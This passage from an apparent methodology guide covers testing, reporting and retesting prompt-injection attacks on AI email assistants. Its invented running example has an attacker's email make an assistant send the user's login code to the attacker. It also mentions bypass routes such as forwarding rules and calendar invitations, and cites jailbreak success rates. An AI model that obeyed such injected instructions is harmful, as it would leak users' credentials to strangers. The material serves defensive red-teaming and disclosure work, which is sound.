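None of the rows match. Some differences, such as the borrowed messages, make the second assistant look safer than it is, while others, such as the missing filter, make it look more dangerous. The company can't correct for them by calculation, because nobody knows how large each effect is.

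Another option is to commission a matched test. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran one for chat models, testing 30 attacks on 10 models with the same test harness, requests and judge. Even there, one number per model was a poor summary. The attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average against GPT-5.1, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. The average depends on which attacks are included, and a real attacker would use the one that works 94% of the time.

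If the company wants to know which assistant better resists a particular message, it should send that message to both. If it wants to know which better resists a determined attacker, it should give the same red team the same time and number of attempts on each. The red team should then try its best message for each assistant on the other, since the Arena showed how much the origin of an attack can matter.

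A matched test can still have too few runs. If the best messages leaked the code in 8 of 20 runs on the first assistant and 3 of 20 on the second, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 48. The company would have some reason to prefer the second assistant, but the two assistants could still be equally secure.

Hardly any two published rates meet all these requirements, but unmatched rates are still useful as descriptions of each system separately. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a descriptive claim about what happened in a test from a claim that one system is safer than another. Each vendor can act on its own rate without the other's. The second vendor learns from the 15% that 30 public messages work against its model, and it can start fixing that today. The first vendor learns from the 40% that one message regularly gets a login code past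 all of its defences.

Rates measured under different conditions can still support a ranking if every known difference works against the conclusion. Suppose both vendors had used the same inboxes, goal and messages, but one assistant leaked in 6% of inboxes within 100 attempts and the other in 20% on the first attempt. The first assistant's single-attempt rate can't be higher than 6%, so it did better in this test even though the attacker had 100 times as many chances.

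## What a credible report contains, and how to retest a fix

The developer who closed the ticket after one harmless run knew that the red team had seen 8 leaks in 20 runs, but knew almost nothing about how the team had produced them, though those details fit on one page.

### What another team needs

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test dates | Providers change the model behind a name, so a later test may involve a different model |
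| Scaffold version | The same model can resist an attack in one scaffold and fall for it in another |
| Settings and filters | Temperature can raise or lower the rate, and a filter may be doing the work that readers credit to the model |
| Tool definitions | A confirmation step or a different error message changes what the agent does next |
| Starting state | A message left over from an earlier run can make the next leak more or less likely |
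| Origin of the attack | A message written for another model is a weaker test than one written for this agent |
| Attempt budget | One success after 500 drafts describes the search, not the final message |
| Stopping and exclusion rules | Stopping at the first leak inflates the rate, and dropping failed runs can distort it |
| Success event, judge and the judge's error rates | A judge with many false alarms reports leaks even after a perfect fix |
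| Counts for each scenario | An average can hide one inbox that leaks every time |
| Full trajectories | Readers can check that a leak was real and see what stopped the other runs |

To show that the leak can happen, the red team needs only the set-up, the attack and the trajectory of one checked leak. Most of the other items matter because the red team also reports a leak rate.

### What official guidance asks for

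Official guidance on reporting mostly concerns ordinary tests of ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It leaves out red teaming and agents, but notes that many of its practices apply to agents anyway. Two of them suit attack testing well. Evaluators who refine a test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

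In the US, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers both language models and agents, but only in automated benchmarks. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), its recommendations include documenting settings, estimating uncertainty, reporting results for individual test items alongside the totals, and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

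The Princeton researchers think the draft is too lax about repeated trials. The draft lists the number of trials per item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty, but the researchers would require several runs of every task and used five in their own study. They also want reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. Both are even more useful for attacks than for ordinary tasks, because averaging counts a misdirected newsletter and a stolen login code equally.

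ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, adds the purpose of the test and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. For example, a red team that also sells mail filters should tell its readers. ISED also wants the prompt and version of any model used as a judge, and confidence intervals for almost every result.

### A one-page report on the email attack

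Here is a report the red team could have sent. Like the rest of the example, its details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A stranger who emails a user can make the assistant send the user's login code to the stranger |
| Result | The code arrived in 8 of 20 runs (40%, 95% interval 22% to 61%) |
| Limits | One message, one inbox and one user request, so the 40% isn't an average over customers |
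| Purpose and interests | To find leaks before release of the next version. The assistant's vendor paid for the test, and the red team sells no security products |
| Dates | 9–11 March 2026, with runs on all three days |
| Model | The provider's version of 17 February 2026. Five fixed, harmless requests each day showed no sign of a change |
| Scaffold and settings | Assistant version 4.2 with customers' default settings: temperature 1, no seed control, mail filter on |
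| Tools | List, search, read and send mail. The send tool doesn't ask for confirmation. Full definitions attached |
| Starting state | 24 messages, including the login code and the attacker's email. New test account and empty memory for each run. Each run began two minutes after the code arrived. Snapshot and its hash attached |
| User's request | A summary of the inbox, in the same words each time |
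| Attack | One email with instructions in its body. Text withheld |
| Origin and budget | Two people wrote it for this assistant in two days. They tried 35 drafts in 140 runs and chose one before the counted runs began |
| Stopping rule | 20 valid runs, fixed in advance |
| Exclusion rule | Exclude a run if the starting state doesn't match the snapshot, the provider still returns an error after three retries, or the mail tool crashes. 20 runs started, none excluded |
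| Judge | A program searched the attacker's test mailbox for the code, including split and spelled-out versions. It was right on all 12 test cases. Two people read all 20 trajectories without seeing its verdicts and reached the same ones |
| Code arrived | Runs 3, 4, 7, 10, 12, 15, 16, 19 |
| Assistant sent the code, but it didn't arrive | Runs 1 and 11 (filter), run 18 (bounced) |
| Assistant read the attack and didn't send the code | Runs 2, 5, 8, 9, 13, 17, 20 |
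| Assistant never opened the attack | Runs 6 and 14 |
| Control | 10 runs without the attacker's email: no code sent, 10 correct summaries |
| How to check | Repeat the attack 13 times. If the true rate is at least 22%, the chance of seeing a leak is about 95% |
| Files | For the vendor: attack text and full trajectories. For everyone: snapshot without the attack, test harness, results of each run and a hash of the attack text |

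With this page, the developer would have known to make 13 runs instead of one. The run numbers show that the leaks were spread over the whole test, so leftover state building up is a less likely cause. The 40% excludes the 140 development runs, but the vendor can use them to judge how hard this message was to find.

### Where to send a finding

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Flaws that vendors define by a security goal, such as protecting data from unauthorised access, were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. A red team would therefore be wise to describe the email finding first as a leaked login code and then as a prompt injection. This framing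 also fits one side of a debate over AI flaws that Piao and colleagues summarise, which treats a leak as a vulnerability whatever mechanism caused it.

Where reporting channels exist, they vary. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares 12 of them and finds that 3 accept anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate between organisations. Many of the AI researchers its team spoke to didn't know which channels existed or which one suited their finding.

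Coordination matters because the same message may work on several companies' assistants. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes a standard template for flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and centres that pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. A company could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of a model it uses, as software teams already do with warnings about the libraries they depend on.

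### Should a bug bounty require a minimum success rate?

Bug bounties pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI opened one for safety problems in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers text from an attacker that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do harm, provided the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The email attack would not qualify, because it reproduces only 40% of the time.

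Other programmes set no number. Anthropic's policy of May 2026 requires steps detailed enough to reproduce the problem and a working proof of concept. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in many companies' models, takes up to two weeks to validate a report and accepts only flaws that affect the latest generation of a model.

OpenAI's only stated reason for its minimum is that the attack should "reliably" hijack the agent. Another reason is probably that somebody has to check every report, and attacks that work more often take fewer tries to confirm. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, while one that works 8% of the time needs 36 tries for a 95% chance. A minimum also discourages reports of flukes from automated searches that try thousands of messages.

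The minimum is a poor test of importance. An attack that succeeds 8% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once if it is repeated every night for a month and the attempts are independent. CAISI's attack that copied out the user's files had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because of the damage it would do.

The 50% threshold is also hard to apply. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number of runs. In 20 runs, an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would reach at least 10 successes only 59% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would do so 24% of the time. A researcher who ran five such batches with the 40% attack would have a 75% chance of getting at least one that qualified. An honest researcher might instead keep improving the message until it passed, which delays the report and produces a more dangerous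 attack.

Rare but severe findings may still be accepted, because OpenAI considers some flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. But SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the top reward of $7,500 is for severe problems that are consistently reproducible, so a researcher whose attack works 8% of the time has little reason to expect a large payment.

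tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), an engineer's blog post, suggests asking for the model version, the exact set of tools, the success rate over at least 20 attempts and a record of one full success. Staff can then test a claim such as 12 successes in 50. This is a better rule, since it puts the work of measuring on the researcher without rejecting anything for being rare. The programme could use the rate to decide how urgently to act and the severity to decide how much to pay. For very rare attacks, it would have to rely on the recorded success, because even a few dozen new runs might show nothing.

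The company that runs the bounty can make reports easier to check. HackerOne, which hosts many of these programmes, advises companies to provide a resettable copy of the system filled with dummy data and to freeze non-critical updates during testing. Otherwise, an update may stop a valid finding from working before anyone has confirmed it.

### Withholding the attack text

Including the full attack text makes a report easier to check but also easier to misuse. ISED suggests preparing different versions for different readers. The developer gets the details it needs for a fix, trusted bodies such as government institutes get sensitive material under controls, and the public gets enough to understand the result. Even the public summary needs care, because ISED warns that readers may be able to work out a technique from a description.

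Publishing the message can also spoil the test. If it ends up in the training data of later models, they may learn to resist only that wording. ISED therefore recommends holding back part of any test set.

Dziemian and colleagues released the environment from their competition without most of the attacks, gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes. Outsiders can download the environment and write their own attacks to see whether they rediscover a weakness, but they can't repeat an attack that was withheld. The government institutes can repeat it, and they could publish their own count of successes without revealing the attack's text.

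Publishing a hash of the attack text also helps. The hash doesn't reveal the message, but if the red team later shares the text, the recipient can compute the hash and confirm that this is the message from March and not an improved version. The team should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, since otherwise somebody could guess likely messages and compare their hashes. A hash doesn't show whether the attack works, so readers also need the results of each run, which the red team can publish safely in the form used in the one-page report.

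Full trajectories are harder to share because they contain the attacker's email, which the model may also quote in its reasoning or summary, so the red team has to remove every copy. *Chronicle* removes secrets before saving a recording but keeps the structure that later tests depend on, and a team could treat the attack text the same way.

Secrecy also harms users, because those who don't hear about a flaw can't check whether it affected them or decide to install an update sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how one researcher hijacked the three companies' coding agents and received bounties, after which the companies said little publicly about the flaws.

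A deadline limits this problem. 0DIN gives the maker of an application up to 120 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. For flaws in a model itself, 0DIN sets no deadline and publishes only once it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. This difference is understandable because retraining a model takes longer than changing a mail tool, but the flaws that are hardest to fix may stay secret the longest.

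### Comparing results before and after a fix

Suppose the developer changes the send tool to block messages to anyone outside the user's contacts. The red team then repeats the attack 20 times and sees no leaks.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the fix had made no difference. The 8 leaks would then be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 runs, and the chance of all 8 falling in the first 20 is C(20,8)/C(40,8), or about 0.0016. Adding the equally uneven opposite case gives p ≈ 0.003, so chance is a poor explanation. The table shows this result and three others, each with the highest remaining leak rate compatible with the new runs (a one-sided 95% limit).

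| Leaks before | Leaks after | p | Remaining rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.003 | 14% |
| 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.16 | 34% |
| 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.49 | 14% |
| 2 of 20 | 0 of 68 | just under 0.05 | 4% |

The first row is good evidence of an improvement but weak evidence of safety. If the remaining leak rate were 14%, an attacker who sent one message a night would have a 65% chance of getting a code within a week. In the third row, even the improvement is in doubt, because an unchanged assistant with a 10% leak rate would get through 20 runs without a leak 12% of the time. It would take 68 harmless runs after the fix to make up for the small number of leaks before it. But a single confirmed leak after the fix would show that it is incomplete.

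The retest alone can't show what caused the improvement. If the provider updated the model between March and the retest, the leaks might have stopped without the new send tool. The red team should therefore run the old and new versions of the assistant side by side, in mixed order. If the old version no longer leaks either, the retest can't show whether the fix works.

The team should also report how often the assistant still tries to send the code, which it did in 11 of the original 20 runs. If that rate hasn't fallen, all the protection comes from the contact list.

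### New messages and ordinary tasks

By the time of a retest, the developer has read the attack text and may have unintentionally blocked only its wording. CAISI's tests showed that resistance to known messages is weak evidence of resistance to new ones, so a retest needs messages the developer hasn't seen.

The red team could write 40 variants that differ in wording, sender and position in the inbox. Some should be designed to get around the fix, for example by asking the assistant to set up a forwarding rule or to put the code in a calendar invitation. The team should first try each variant on the old version, because a message that never worked can't show that the fix works. If 20 variants succeed at least once on the old version, running each of them five times on the new version gives 100 runs. If none leaks, the remaining leak rate for such messages is probably below about 9%, assuming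 a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same variant. Running 100 different working variants once each, again with no leaks, would lower that limit to about 3%.

If time allows, the team should then repeat its whole search with full knowledge of the fix, again using two days and 140 runs. This most closely imitates an attacker who notices that the old message has stopped working and looks for another.

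The fix also has to leave the assistant useful. Blocking all outgoing email would prevent leaks by email, but nobody would want an assistant that couldn't send any. The developer should test ordinary tasks, especially those that resemble the attack, such as replying to a new customer or forwarding a door code to a guest at the user's request. The contact list would block both if the recipients were new. The tests should also vary the wording of requests, because the Princeton researchers found that agents can fail when somebody rephrases a task without changing its meaning.

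A small set of tasks will miss moderate damage from a fix. If the assistant completed 19 of 20 tasks before the fix and 17 of 20 after it, chance could easily explain the difference (p ≈ 0.6). To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the completion rate from 95% to 85%, a tester needs about 140 tasks on each version.

### A test to keep

Fixes can stop working when somebody changes the model, the scaffold or a tool, so the developer should keep two tests.

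The first test uses cut-point replay to send the call recorded in run 3 to the new send tool, and checks that the tool blocks it. The test takes almost no time and uses no model, so it can run after every code change. Its tolerance should be zero. Chawla and Koul recommend storing the recording with the program's code, and making a new one if the replay stops because the number of steps has changed. But each recording covers only one input, so this test can't detect a new route for the leak.

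The second test runs the live model against the original message and the variants, say 60 runs every week and after every model update. Here the developer has to state a tolerance for each outcome:

- No leaks. One confirmed leak reopens the ticket. If the leak rate had returned to 5%, 60 runs would catch it about 95% of the time.
- At most 40 attempts to send the code. If the assistant still tries in 55% of runs, chance alone would exceed this limit about 3% of the time.
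- At least 90% of ordinary tasks completed, measured on a separate set.

The number of attempts will sometimes exceed the limit by chance. With weekly tests, the probability of at least one such false alarm in a year is about three in four, so the developer should run a second batch before looking for a cause, unless the first batch included a leak.
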